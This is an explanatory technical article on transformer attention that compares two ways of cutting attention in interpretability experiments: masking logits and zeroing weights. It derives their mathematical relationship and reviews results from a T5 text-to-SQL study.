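# Whether attention weights or pre-softmax logits carry information between tokens in transformers

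## How does attention move information from one token to another?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, updates these vectors layer by layer, and then uses them to predict the next word, a translation or some other output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it.

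In a transformer layer, a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately, while attention combines vectors from different tokens. *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (Shao and Nakashole, 2024) points out that attention is the only mechanism that can move information between tokens. If a pronoun depends on a noun three sentences earlier, attention has to carry information from the noun's position to the pronoun's.

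To learn what information passes between two groups of tokens, researchers block the attention between them and see what the model then gets wrong. They can block either the attention weights or the attention logits that determine those weights, and the choice can change the result.

### One head, step by step

Each head in an attention layer runs a separate attention calculation in parallel with the others, using its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. Their token vectors had 512 numbers, and each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers.

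Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. One head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query belongs to the token receiving information. The keys and values belong to the source tokens, which might supply it. The model matches the query against the keys, and the values contain the information that can be passed on.

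The head then scores each source $j$ for the receiving token $i$. This score is the attention logit, a dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The scaling keeps the logits from growing with the head dimension $d$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits would push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero.

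T5, the model family that Shao and Nakashole studied, changes this formula in two ways. First, it adds a learned number to each logit that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave each head 32 of these numbers, which cover increasingly wide ranges of distance up to 128 tokens. All greater distances share one number. Second, T5 doesn't divide by $\sqrt{d}$ (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The steps after the logit stay the same.

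Next comes the softmax, which turns one token's logits into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every source that token $i$ may read. The weights are all positive and add up to one, so each weight is a share of the total. In a made-up example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", each word is one token, and a head at "in" gives "Colosseum" a logit of 2, "in" itself a logit of 1, and the other two words 0. The weights are about 0.61 for "Colosseum", 0.22 for "in" and 0.08 for each of the others. If the logit of "Colosseum" rises to 3 and the other logits stay the same, its weight rises to 0.81 and the weight on "in" falls by half, to 0.11.

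A logit depends on one query and one key, while a weight depends on the query and every key it can attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the attention pattern (the full set of weights) as the result of competition between scores at different positions. The paper adds that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to another.

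Softmax rarely gives nearly all the weight to one source token. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and found that the gap between the highest and lowest logit in each head averaged 5.69. A gap of that size gives the top source about 300 times the weight of the bottom one, but the total weight is shared among thousands of sources. They also proved that if logits stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows.

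With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

This sum is the head output. A last learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts it back to the size of the token vectors, and the layer adds the projected results of all its heads to the vector that was already there:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O\, y_i$$

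The usual description of this step has the heads' outputs joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results, which is why it makes sense to study heads one at a time. They call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding (its starting vector) and everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. (Real models also rescale the vectors at each layer, a step called layer normalisation that the formulas here leave out.)

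Since everything after the softmax is linear, the projected output is a sum of one term per source token, $a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this decomposition. Each source's contribution is its weight times its transformed value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. In BERT, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average within a head, so the weights alone don't fully measure contribution even for ordinary tokens.

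### Which tokens can read which

The original transformer has two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that produces the output one token at a time. Together they use attention in three ways. All three use the same formula, but they differ in where the queries, keys and values come from and in which tokens can attend to which.

| Kind of attention | Queries from | Keys and values from | What a token can read |
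|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | Input tokens | Input tokens | Every input token, earlier or later |
| Decoder self-attention | Output tokens | Output tokens | Itself and earlier output tokens |
| Decoder cross-attention | Output tokens | The encoder's final vectors | Every input token |

A causal mask restricts decoder self-attention. During training the model receives the whole correct output at once, so without a mask it could copy the next word. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this by setting the logits of all later positions to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero and the weights of the permitted tokens still sum to one.

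T5 keeps both the encoder and the decoder, but some models keep only one. BERT has only an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other. GPT-style models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the answer as a single sequence under a causal mask, so information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

The layout also determines which tokens compete for attention weight. In a standard encoder-decoder model, decoder self-attention and cross-attention are separate sublayers, each with its own softmax, so a high weight on an earlier output word doesn't reduce the weights on the input words. In a GPT-style model, input and output words share one softmax, so it does. Some newer encoder-decoder models also use a shared softmax. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) merged the two decoder sublayers into one, normalising the logits for input and output tokens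 together. In its test, the merger removed 6.5% of the parameters and lowered an average score of 47.8 by about 0.3 points. Findings about competition between input and output tokens in T5 may not apply to models with this merged design.

Information can also travel in several hops. After one layer, the residual stream at each position holds information from other positions, which a later layer can pass on. If the link from token A to token C is cut, information can still move from A to B in one layer and from B to C in the next. Researchers therefore usually cut the links for whole groups of tokens across a range of layers.

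### Changing one quantity and rerunning the model

Inspecting attention weights does not show whether the model uses the information a head delivers. Researchers test this with causal interventions. They run the model and record its output, then run it again with one internal quantity overwritten, let the rest of the calculation proceed as normal, and measure how much the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the technique similarly.

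Activation patching and ablation test different things because they replace the original quantity with different values. Activation patching uses a value from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving an activation (an internal vector) while the model processes "The Louvre is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation has to do with which landmark the prompt names. Ablation usually replaces the activation with zero. This test is less specific, because it worsens the model's output if the activation mattered for anything, including the fact that the sentence is in English.

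The same approach works on attention itself. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) tested whether attention heads carry gender bias. The researchers took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapped "she" for "he", and intervened on the attention weights from that last word to the rest of the sentence, first one head at a time and then several together. In attention knockout, the ablation version, researchers remove the attention between chosen positions in chosen layers, either by setting weights to zero after the softmax or by setting logits to minus infinity before it.

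An unchanged output in such experiments does not necessarily mean that the relevant information sat elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets it that way. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which two components must both be right before the answer changes, so patching either one alone does nothing. They also describe backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the head that normally does a job; in one study the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small loss after a cut can therefore mean that the model had another route. A large loss is also ambiguous, because some of the damage may come from how unusual the edit is. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and ablation tends to push a model further from its training conditions than patching does.

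### Three things "carrying information" can mean

Whether weights or logits carry information between tokens depends on what "carry" means, and the answer is different in each of three senses.

If carrying information literally means being the content that moves, then the value vectors carry it, and neither the weights nor the logits do. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, makes the same division, using "routing" for the weights and "reads" for the values. A weight is a single number that scales a value vector without changing its direction.

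"Carry" can also mean controlling how much information from each source token gets through. In this sense, the weights carry information directly, and the logits do so indirectly by determining the weights. The logits affect the output only through the weights. Adding 5 to every logit in a row, for example, leaves the weights and everything computed from them unchanged. This control can determine what the model says. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model normally continues with "Sally". The researchers identified the heads that linked the two places and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" component from the "Sally" token, but only where it entered those heads' logits. The heads' values still contained the information about "Sally", but the model stopped repeating the name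 and produced generic aunt names instead.

There is a third possibility, which is that the pattern of weights itself tells later layers something. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* offers a clean case. That study (2023) looked at decoders with no built-in signal for word order and proved that their first layer can nevertheless work out each token's absolute position. The trick is simple. Let every token have the same key, so that all logits are equal and the token at position $i$ spreads its attention evenly, with a weight of $1/i$ on each source. Let the value be 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. The head output is then

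$$y_i = \frac{1}{i}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{i}\cdot 0 + \dots + \frac{1}{i}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{i}$$

and a later layer can read the position off it. The start token's value is the same in every text and at every position, so the information about position comes entirely from the weight. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, which is weaker than showing that trained models use them.

Even in that case, the attention pattern can affect later layers only if the value vectors differ between sources. Later layers in a standard transformer receive only the head output, not the weights themselves. If every source had the same value vector $v$, the output would be $v$ whatever the weights were, because the weights sum to one.

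Cutting attention to a source token stops that token's content from arriving, sets its share of the attention to zero, and leaves an attention pattern that the model may never have produced in training. A drop in accuracy alone does not show which of these changes caused it.

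## What does masking a logit change that zeroing a weight does not?

Masking a source's logit increases the head's attention weights on the other sources, because the softmax then divides all of the attention among those that remain. Zeroing a weight after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so the weights no longer sum to one. Both methods stop the head from adding the blocked source's value vector to its output.

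### One head: same direction, different length

Take one query $i$ in one head. Let $B$ be the set of blocked sources, $R$ the set of remaining sources, and $m$ the attention mass that the query gave to the blocked sources before the cut:

$$m = \sum_{j \in B} a_{ij}$$

Weight zeroing deletes the terms for $B$ and keeps the rest of the sum:

$$y_i^{W} = \sum_{j \in R} a_{ij} v_j$$

Under logit masking, the blocked sources also drop out of the denominator of the softmax, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Write $Z$ for the original denominator. The remaining sources made up a share $1-m$ of it, so the new denominator is $(1-m)Z$, and each remaining weight becomes

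$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{(1-m)Z} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-m}$$

Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, so the factor comes out of the sum:

$$y_i^{L} = \frac{1}{1-m}\, y_i^{W}$$

The two head outputs therefore point the same way and differ only in length. Compared with the output under weight zeroing, the output under logit masking is 1.11 times as long at $m = 0.1$, twice as long at $m = 0.5$ and 10 times as long at $m = 0.9$. In the earlier example, "The Colosseum is in", the head at "in" gave "Colosseum" a weight of 0.61. Zeroing that weight leaves 0.22 on "in" and 0.08 on each of the other two words. Masking the logit for "Colosseum" instead raises the weight on "in" to 0.58 and the other two to 0.21 each.

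Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the same formula to estimate how much one step of a model's written reasoning affects later steps. They describe the edit as setting attention weights to zero, but they also divide the remaining weights by one minus the total weight removed, which has the same effect as masking the logits. Because a paper's description of its edit can mislead, the better test is whether the remaining weights still sum to one.

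Weight zeroing also leaves one link between the blocked source and the output, because the source's key still counts in the denominator. A better match between that key and the query makes $m$ larger and the head output shorter. Logit masking removes this link too. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) points out that the masked output does not depend on the blocked inputs. It equals the output of self-attention run on the unmasked inputs alone.

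The leftover link can cause a bug when programs pad short sets with dummy items, which should not affect the output. Sadek and Yilmaz (2026), in *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation*, studied attention pooling, which takes a softmax-weighted average over a set of items, such as the thousands of image patches in a microscope slide. Suppose two real items have values 2 and 6 and every logit is 0, so the average should be 4. If the program zeroes the values of $p$ dummy items but leaves them in the softmax, the result is $8/(2+p)$, so two dummy items reduce it from 4 to 2. In a test with three two-dimensional items, adding two dummy items changed the output from (2.057, 1.353) to (1.356, 0.892). Both coordinates shrank by the same factor, 0.66, because the dummy items only enlarged the shared denominator. Sadek and Yilmaz proved, with the proof checker Lean, that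 dummy items have no effect once the program also removes them from the denominator.

### Several heads: the direction changes too

A layer has many heads, each with its own $m$. Suppose we block source A in a layer with two heads. Before the block, head 1 gives sources A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values in that head are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Head 2 gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.9, and B's value in that head is (1, 0). For simplicity, we omit the output projection, so the layer's output is the sum of the two heads' outputs.

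| | Mass on A | Output after weight zeroing | Output after logit masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.5) |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | (0.9, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| Sum | | (0.9, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.5) |

Within each head, the two cuts give outputs in the same direction. The sums point in different directions, about 13 degrees from the horizontal axis after weight zeroing and 27 degrees after logit masking, because renormalisation multiplies head 1 by 2.5 and head 2 by only 1.11. With the output projections back in, the layer's output under logit masking is

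$$\sum_h \frac{1}{1-m_h}\, W_O^{h}\, y_i^{W,h}$$

This has the same direction as the output under weight zeroing if every head has the same $m$, and usually not otherwise.

Renormalisation has the largest effect on the heads that attended most to the blocked sources. If a head gave 99% of its attention to those sources, the sources that shared the other 1% now supply its whole output, each with 100 times its earlier weight.

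Heads in real models differ this much. Shao and Nakashole studied a T5 model that turns questions about a database into SQL queries. For database columns that belonged in the query, one head in a late encoder layer gave on average 73% of the column's attention to the user's question, while another head in the same layer gave almost none. Masking the question would multiply what remains of a head's output by 3.7 if the question held 73% of the attention, but would change almost nothing if it held close to none.

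### How the difference grows in later layers

A difference in length would matter even in a layer with one head, because the layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream at a token is (2, 0) and the head gives 90% of its attention to blocked sources. If zeroing the weights leaves a head output of (0, 0.2), masking the logits gives (0, 2). Adding these outputs to the residual stream gives (2, 0.2) and (2, 2), which point about 39 degrees apart.

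How much the attention output changes the direction of the residual stream depends on its size relative to what was already there. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured this balance in models that learn by filling in hidden words, and found that well under half of a token's updated vector came from other tokens rather than from the token itself. When other tokens normally supply the smaller part, multiplying their contribution by 5 or 10 can change the balance considerably.

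Layer normalisation does not remove the difference. It would cancel the factor $1/(1-m)$ if it acted on one head's output alone, but in BERT-style encoders it acts on the sum of the attention output and the residual stream, as the formulas in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) show. A simplified normalisation that scales the two example vectors to length 1 turns (2, 0.2) into (0.995, 0.100) and (2, 2) into (0.707, 0.707). The first component, which comes from the residual stream, was 2 in both vectors but is now 0.995 after zeroing the weight and 0.707 after masking the logit.

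The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these vectors, so its logits and its attention mass on the blocked sources also differ between the two runs. The factor $1/(1-m)$ is therefore exact only in the first layer that the researcher cuts, where both runs still have the same input. Wei and colleagues, who apply their formula in a single layer, acknowledge that removing a reasoning step would also change the keys and values of later steps, but they leave this out as a second-order effect.

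Logit masking can also strengthen an indirect route between two tokens when the direct link is cut. If a researcher cuts the link from token A to token C, but A's content can still reach C through token B, logit masking raises C's weight on B along with its other remaining weights. If C had given A 60% of its attention, A's content now arrives through B at 2.5 times the strength it has under weight zeroing. When a cut affects every hop of a longer route, the factors multiply. With $m = 0.5$ at each of three hops, content arrives 8 times as strongly, ignoring any effect of normalisation or changed logits.

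### Three equivalences

Papers describe attention cuts in several ways, and some descriptions that look different amount to the same edit.

Weight zeroing is equivalent to value zeroing when both apply to the same pairs of query and source in the same layer. Source $j$ contributes $a_{ij} v_j$ to query $i$, and this term disappears whichever factor is zero:

$$0 \cdot v_j = a_{ij} \cdot 0 = 0$$

Zeroing a weight leaves the other terms in the attention sum unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses value zeroing to measure how much one token's representation depends on another token in BERT and two similar encoders. When the layer computes token $i$, the method replaces the value vector of token $j$ with zeros in every head and leaves all queries, keys and weights unchanged. It then uses cosine distance to measure how much the direction of the layer's output for token $i$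 has changed.

The restriction to the same pairs is necessary because all queries share a source's value vector. Setting that vector to zero for every query would cut the source off from the whole text, including itself. Zeroing the source's input vector $x_j$ would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention weights, which is why the paper rejects that approach.

Masking a logit is equivalent to zeroing the weight and then renormalising. The derivation for one head already proves this, since each remaining weight changes from $a_{ij}$ to $a_{ij}/(1-m)$. Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) give a matrix version in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*. They multiply the weights by a mask of ones and zeros and divide each row by its new sum, which gives the same result as putting minus infinity inside the softmax. In their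 last line, they write this as the softmax of the mask times the logits, which is incorrect if taken literally, because multiplying a logit by zero makes it 0, and a source with a logit of 0 still receives attention.

Adding $\log f$ to a logit, for some $f$ above zero, is equivalent to multiplying the weight by $f$ and then renormalising. The proof follows from the exponential in the softmax:

$$\exp(s_{ij} + \log f) = f \exp(s_{ij})$$

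If the edit applies to every source in $B$, the new denominator is $(1 - m + fm)Z$, and the weights become

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{f\,a_{ij}}{1-m+fm} \ \text{ for } j \in B, \qquad a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-m+fm} \ \text{ for } j \in R$$

Adding $\ln f$ to a source token's logit multiplies its exponential by $f$ before the softmax normalizes. At $f = 1$ nothing changes, and as $f$ approaches zero the edit becomes logit masking. Values in between reduce the source's weight without removing it. With $f = 0.5$, a source with a weight of 0.6 falls to 0.43 and the other weights grow by a factor of 1.43.

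Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, built this edit into a transformer for finding causal links between time series. Their model learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of variables and adds the logarithm of the gate to the logit. A small constant added to the gate keeps the logarithm finite, so a gate of zero suppresses a source almost completely. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, use the same kind of edit to suppress attention sinks in image generators.

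*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) multiplies logits instead of masking them. To find the parts of a prompt that a prediction depends on, it multiplies the logits of one token at a time by 0.1. This is meant to suppress the token, but it can increase the attention the token gets. A logit of 2 falls to 0.2, which reduces the token's weight relative to the other sources to about a sixth of what it was. But a logit of −2 rises to −0.2, which makes the relative weight six times larger. Adding the same constant to every logit beforehand would also change the effect of the multiplication, although it makes no difference to an ordinary softmax.

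### When the cut masks every source

The factor $1/(1-m)$ has no value at $m = 1$, when the cut blocks every source that a query could attend to. Zeroing the weights then gives a head output of zero, while masking the logits leaves the output undefined because the softmax divides zero by zero. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) therefore defines softmax as a partial function, one with no value for some inputs. It adds that ordinary causal masks never cause the problem, since they leave each token at least one position to attend to. A knockout experiment can cause it, for example by blocking all cross-attention at once.

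When a mask covers every source, the result depends on how the program represents minus infinity. *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)*, a change to the neural-network library PyTorch, gives examples with four logits. If all four are minus infinity, the softmax returns NaN ("not a number") for each weight, and the NaNs spread through later calculations. If all four are minus one million, each weight is 0.25 because the logits are equal, so the head returns the plain average of the values that the researcher meant to block. With this change, PyTorch's attention function now outputs zero when the mask covers every source, so masking the logits and zeroing the weights give the same result.

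Sadek and Yilmaz masked both items in a set of two, with values (1, 2) and (3, 4), and each convention gave a different result. Setting the logits to minus infinity gave NaN, setting them to minus one billion gave (2, 3), and their own definition, which guards against division by zero, gave (0, 0).

Some programs mask logits by subtracting the same large number from each one instead of overwriting it. If every logit in a row is masked this way, softmax cancels the shift, so the mask may have no effect, depending on rounding. Near 10,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent differences of about 0.001, so the original weights survive almost unchanged. Near one billion, the numbers are spaced 64 apart, so ordinary logits round to the same value and the attention becomes uniform.

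These problems arise only when no source remains. If at least one does, a large negative number works in practice because the resulting weight rounds to zero. Wu and Summa subtracted 10,000 from the logits of the tokens they wanted to suppress, and the share of attention on those tokens fell from as much as 9.5% to below 0.001%. A logit of minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a collection of coding errors with machine-checked proofs, treats this as a separate case from a large finite number. It also describes a bug that reverses the mask, blocking the permitted tokens and admitting the forbidden ones. Accuracy tests alone may not reveal such a mistake, so it is safer to inspect the weights after masking.

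In one condition of the T5 experiment, Shao and Nakashole masked the full attention matrix at the logits and still reported accuracies. If they had set every logit to exactly minus infinity, with no special rule for empty rows, the model would have produced only NaNs. Their code must have used a finite number, a rule for empty rows or a mask that left some entries open, but they don't specify which in their description of the two cuts.

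### Direct contribution and readjustment

The choice of cut also changes what the experiment measures. Let $\bar v_B$ be the average value vector of the blocked sources, weighted by the attention they received, and $\bar v_R$ the same average for the remaining sources. The original head output is

$$y_i = m\,\bar v_B + (1-m)\,\bar v_R$$

Weight zeroing leaves $(1-m)\bar v_R$, and logit masking leaves $\bar v_R$. Subtracting each from the original gives the amount that each cut takes away:

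$$y_i - y_i^{W} = m\,\bar v_B, \qquad y_i - y_i^{L} = m\,\bar v_B - m\,\bar v_R$$

Zeroing the weights of the blocked sources removes their direct contribution to the output. Masking their logits removes the same contribution and also redistributes the freed attention among the other sources, which adds $m\,\bar v_R$ to the output. Masking has the same effect as leaving the weights alone and replacing each blocked value with the average of the remaining ones.

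Either masking a logit or zeroing a weight can have the larger effect on a head's output. Suppose a head gives source A a weight of 0.6 and source B a weight of 0.4, each source's value is a single number, and A's value is 1. The table shows the effect of blocking A both ways for three values of B.

| Value of B | Original output | After weight zeroing | After logit masking | Size of change, weight zeroing | Size of change, logit masking |
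|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A has the same weight and value in every row, so zeroing its weight always changes the output by 0.6. Masking its logit changes the output by anywhere from 0 to 1.2, depending only on B. Logit masking leaves the output unchanged when the remaining sources have the same content as the blocked one, and changes it more than weight zeroing does when their content points the opposite way.

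The same split appears when the edit is very small. Raising one weight slightly, with the others fixed, changes the head output in proportion to $v_j$. Raising one logit slightly changes every weight in the row, and the effect on the output is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(v_j - y_i)$$

A source whose value equals the current head output has no effect through its logit, however much attention it receives.

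Masking a logit and zeroing a weight are both causal interventions, but only masking changes the head's other attention weights. The other logits stay fixed and softmax recomputes the weights from them, so masking tests what the head would have produced if the source token had not been available. Zeroing leaves the other weights as they were and tests what the head's output loses when the source token contributes nothing.

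Logits affect the output only through the weights, so setting the masked weights to zero and the remaining weights to $a_{ij}/(1-m)$ would reproduce logit masking exactly. A difference in results between masking a logit and zeroing a weight therefore cannot mean that logits carry information past the weights. In the first layer where the two methods are applied, their outputs differ in each head by exactly the readjustment term $m\,\bar v_R$, and any differences in later layers follow from it.

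Zeroing a weight makes the weights sum to less than one, which the softmax never produces during training. Shao and Nakashole note that masking a logit keeps a valid distribution. However, masking can give most of a head's attention to sources that the head had almost ignored, and later layers may never have received such a mixture from that head.

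## What happened when both cuts were made in the same encoder-decoder model?

In the encoder of a T5 model, masking logits sometimes did far more damage than zeroing weights on the same links, though in the decoder it sometimes did less. Shao and Nakashole released these results in April 2024 and presented them that June at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. For example, when they cut the encoder's attention from the list of tables and columns to the user's question, the model's score for choosing the right column fell to 0.9071 under weight zeroing and to 0.6879 under logit masking.

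### The task, the inputs and the score

The model translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One question in the data asks for the average horsepower of all cars produced before 1980, and the correct query is

`SELECT avg(horsepower) FROM cars_data WHERE year < 1980`

To write it, the model has to pick two columns (`horsepower` and `year`), a table (`cars_data`), and syntax tokens (SQL words and symbols such as `SELECT`, `avg` and `<`). Shao and Nakashole score these three categories separately.

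The input has three main sections. The text is the user's question. The structure is a list of the database's tables and columns, written as one long sequence. The prefix is a set of ten learned vectors that the other tokens can attend to. It comes from prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training these extra vectors and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The model was T5-large, with about 770 million parameters. The self-node is the set of input tokens for the column or table the model has to name next, and the structure context is the rest of the structure.

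Shao and Nakashole ran their tests on the 1,034 examples in the development set of Spider, a public collection of questions about many different databases.

Each score is an average probability, although the paper calls it an accuracy. For every column, table name or syntax token that the uncut model predicted correctly, the model being tested receives the correct query up to that point, and the paper records the probability that the model assigns to the right continuation. A name with several tokens gets the probability of its least probable token. In a related test with nothing corrupted, columns scored 0.9905 and table names 0.9906, so losses should be measured from about 0.99 rather than from 1.

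In the paper's notation, "S → T" means that structure tokens attend to the text, so the structure supplies the queries and the text supplies the keys and values. Information moves opposite to the arrow, from the question into the structure.

### In the encoder, the gap depends on which link is cut

The table gives scores after cuts in every encoder layer. The first number in each cell is for weight zeroing and the second for logit masking.

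| Link removed from the encoder | Columns | Table names | Syntax tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure reading question | 0.9071 / 0.6879 | 0.9319 / 0.6925 | 0.9926 / 0.9845 |
| Question reading structure | 0.9671 / 0.9543 | 0.9737 / 0.9732 | 0.9933 / 0.9919 |
| Both of the above | 0.8416 / 0.6138 | 0.9106 / 0.6302 | 0.9878 / 0.9788 |
| Structure reading prefix | 0.8459 / 0.8317 | 0.6130 / 0.6515 | 0.9829 / 0.9830 |
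| Question and structure reading prefix | 0.5793 / 0.5778 | 0.4773 / 0.4781 | 0.8976 / 0.9022 |
| Question reading question | 0.8048 / 0.7631 | 0.9441 / 0.9304 | 0.9432 / 0.9268 |
| Structure reading structure | 0.5213 / 0.4601 | 0.3604 / 0.3727 | 0.9320 / 0.9582 |

For columns and table names, masking lowers scores much more than zeroing only when the cut stops the structure from attending to the question. Cutting the opposite direction has little effect under either method. Syntax tokens show almost no gap between the methods, but their scores stay near the maximum when the structure can't attend to the question, which leaves little room for a gap.

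Cutting structure tokens off from the prefix by zeroing weights lowers the column score to 0.8459, a bigger loss than cutting them off from the question. Masking the same links lowers the score only slightly further, to 0.8317, and for table names it gives a better score than zeroing. Masking can therefore do little more harm than zeroing even when the source matters a good deal to the model.

Results by layer range complicate the picture further. These are the column scores, again with weight zeroing first:

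| Link removed from the encoder | Low layers | High layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure reading question | 0.9929 / 0.9847 | 0.9647 / 0.8381 | 0.9071 / 0.6879 |
| Structure reading structure | 0.9574 / 0.6859 | 0.6447 / 0.5708 | 0.5213 / 0.4601 |

Stopping the structure from reading the question in the low layers hardly changes the score. The gap between the two cuts on that link appears in the high layers. When the structure can't read itself, the gap is wide in the low layers (0.9574 against 0.6859), and it is wider for table names (0.9350 against 0.5448). Blocking this link also stops a column from attending to its own tokens, where low-layer attention is concentrated, so masking forces the heads to give all their attention to sources they had mostly ignored. Weight zeroing leaves those heads with a small output, while the column's own content stays available in the residual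 stream.

When all layers are cut, the structure-to-structure gap shrinks to 0.06 for columns and reverses slightly for table names. Both cuts do heavy damage at that point, so the small gap is weak evidence that they have similar effects inside the model.

How much a column's score drops also depends on whether the question names the column. Of 1,436 columns that Shao and Nakashole grouped this way, 791 matched the question's wording exactly, 443 partly and 202 not at all. With the structure cut off from the question, the groups scored 0.9461, 0.8613 and 0.8456, respectively. The weighted average of these scores fits the result for weight zeroing, not the one for masking. A column named in the question is easier to find without help from the encoder, presumably because the decoder still has access to the question.

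Shao and Nakashole also tried a third way to keep the question out of the structure. They replaced the question's embeddings with zeros while the encoder processed the structure, then gave the decoder the resulting structure along with a clean encoding of the question. Columns scored 0.6152, and table names 0.4472. These scores are only roughly comparable to those from the attention cuts, because blank embeddings change the keys and therefore the attention weights as well. Still, the result for columns is much closer to logit masking than to weight zeroing. Blanking replaces the question's contribution with vectors computed from blank tokens, and masking replaces it with a larger share of the other sources, while weight zeroing removes it without replacing it.

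### In the decoder, masking is sometimes the milder cut

The next table shows column scores after cuts to the decoder's cross-attention, with weight zeroing first.

| What the decoder cannot read | Low layers | High layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.9588 / 0.9565 | 0.9815 / 0.9835 | 0.9063 / 0.9132 |
| Structure | 0.8746 / 0.8067 | 0.3577 / 0.5050 | 0.3239 / 0.4333 |
| Self-node | 0.9505 / 0.9320 | 0.3911 / 0.5857 | 0.3840 / 0.5382 |
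| Structure context | 0.9420 / 0.9551 | 0.9867 / 0.9981 | 0.9429 / 0.9876 |
| Prefix | 0.9260 / 0.9199 | 0.9806 / 0.9746 | 0.9114 / 0.9025 |

Cutting the decoder off from the question lowers the score by about the same amount under both methods. The drop is 0.007 smaller with logit masking, but that difference is too small to support a conclusion, especially as the tables give no margins of error. Cutting the decoder off from the structure, or from the column it has to name, lowers the score far more, and masking clearly does less damage than weight zeroing. The gap is even larger for table names, which score 0.0672 under weight zeroing and 0.3137 under logit masking when the decoder has no access to the structure.

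In the low decoder layers, as in the encoder, masking the structure does more damage than zeroing it (0.8067 against 0.8746), and the same is true of the self-node. The reversal comes from the high decoder layers, where masking does less damage than zeroing.

One possible reason is that the decoder can copy a name from the question. Without the structure, columns named exactly in the question scored 0.4410, partly matching columns 0.1353, and the rest 0.1946. These averages are also close to the weight-zeroing result. Masking the structure would strengthen what the heads still read from the question, which could help with copying. Shao and Nakashole don't report the same breakdown under masking, so this explanation is untested.

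The structure-context row needs a different reading because this cut hides every table and column except the one the model should name, which partly gives away the answer. Masking then raises the weight on the correct column, the question and the prefix, and the score reaches 0.9876, close to the uncut level, or 0.9981 when only the high layers are masked. Weight zeroing also leaves the correct column visible but doesn't increase its weight, and the score is 0.9429. This is the clearest case in the study where renormalisation probably helps, and the choice of which sources to hide made that likely from the start.

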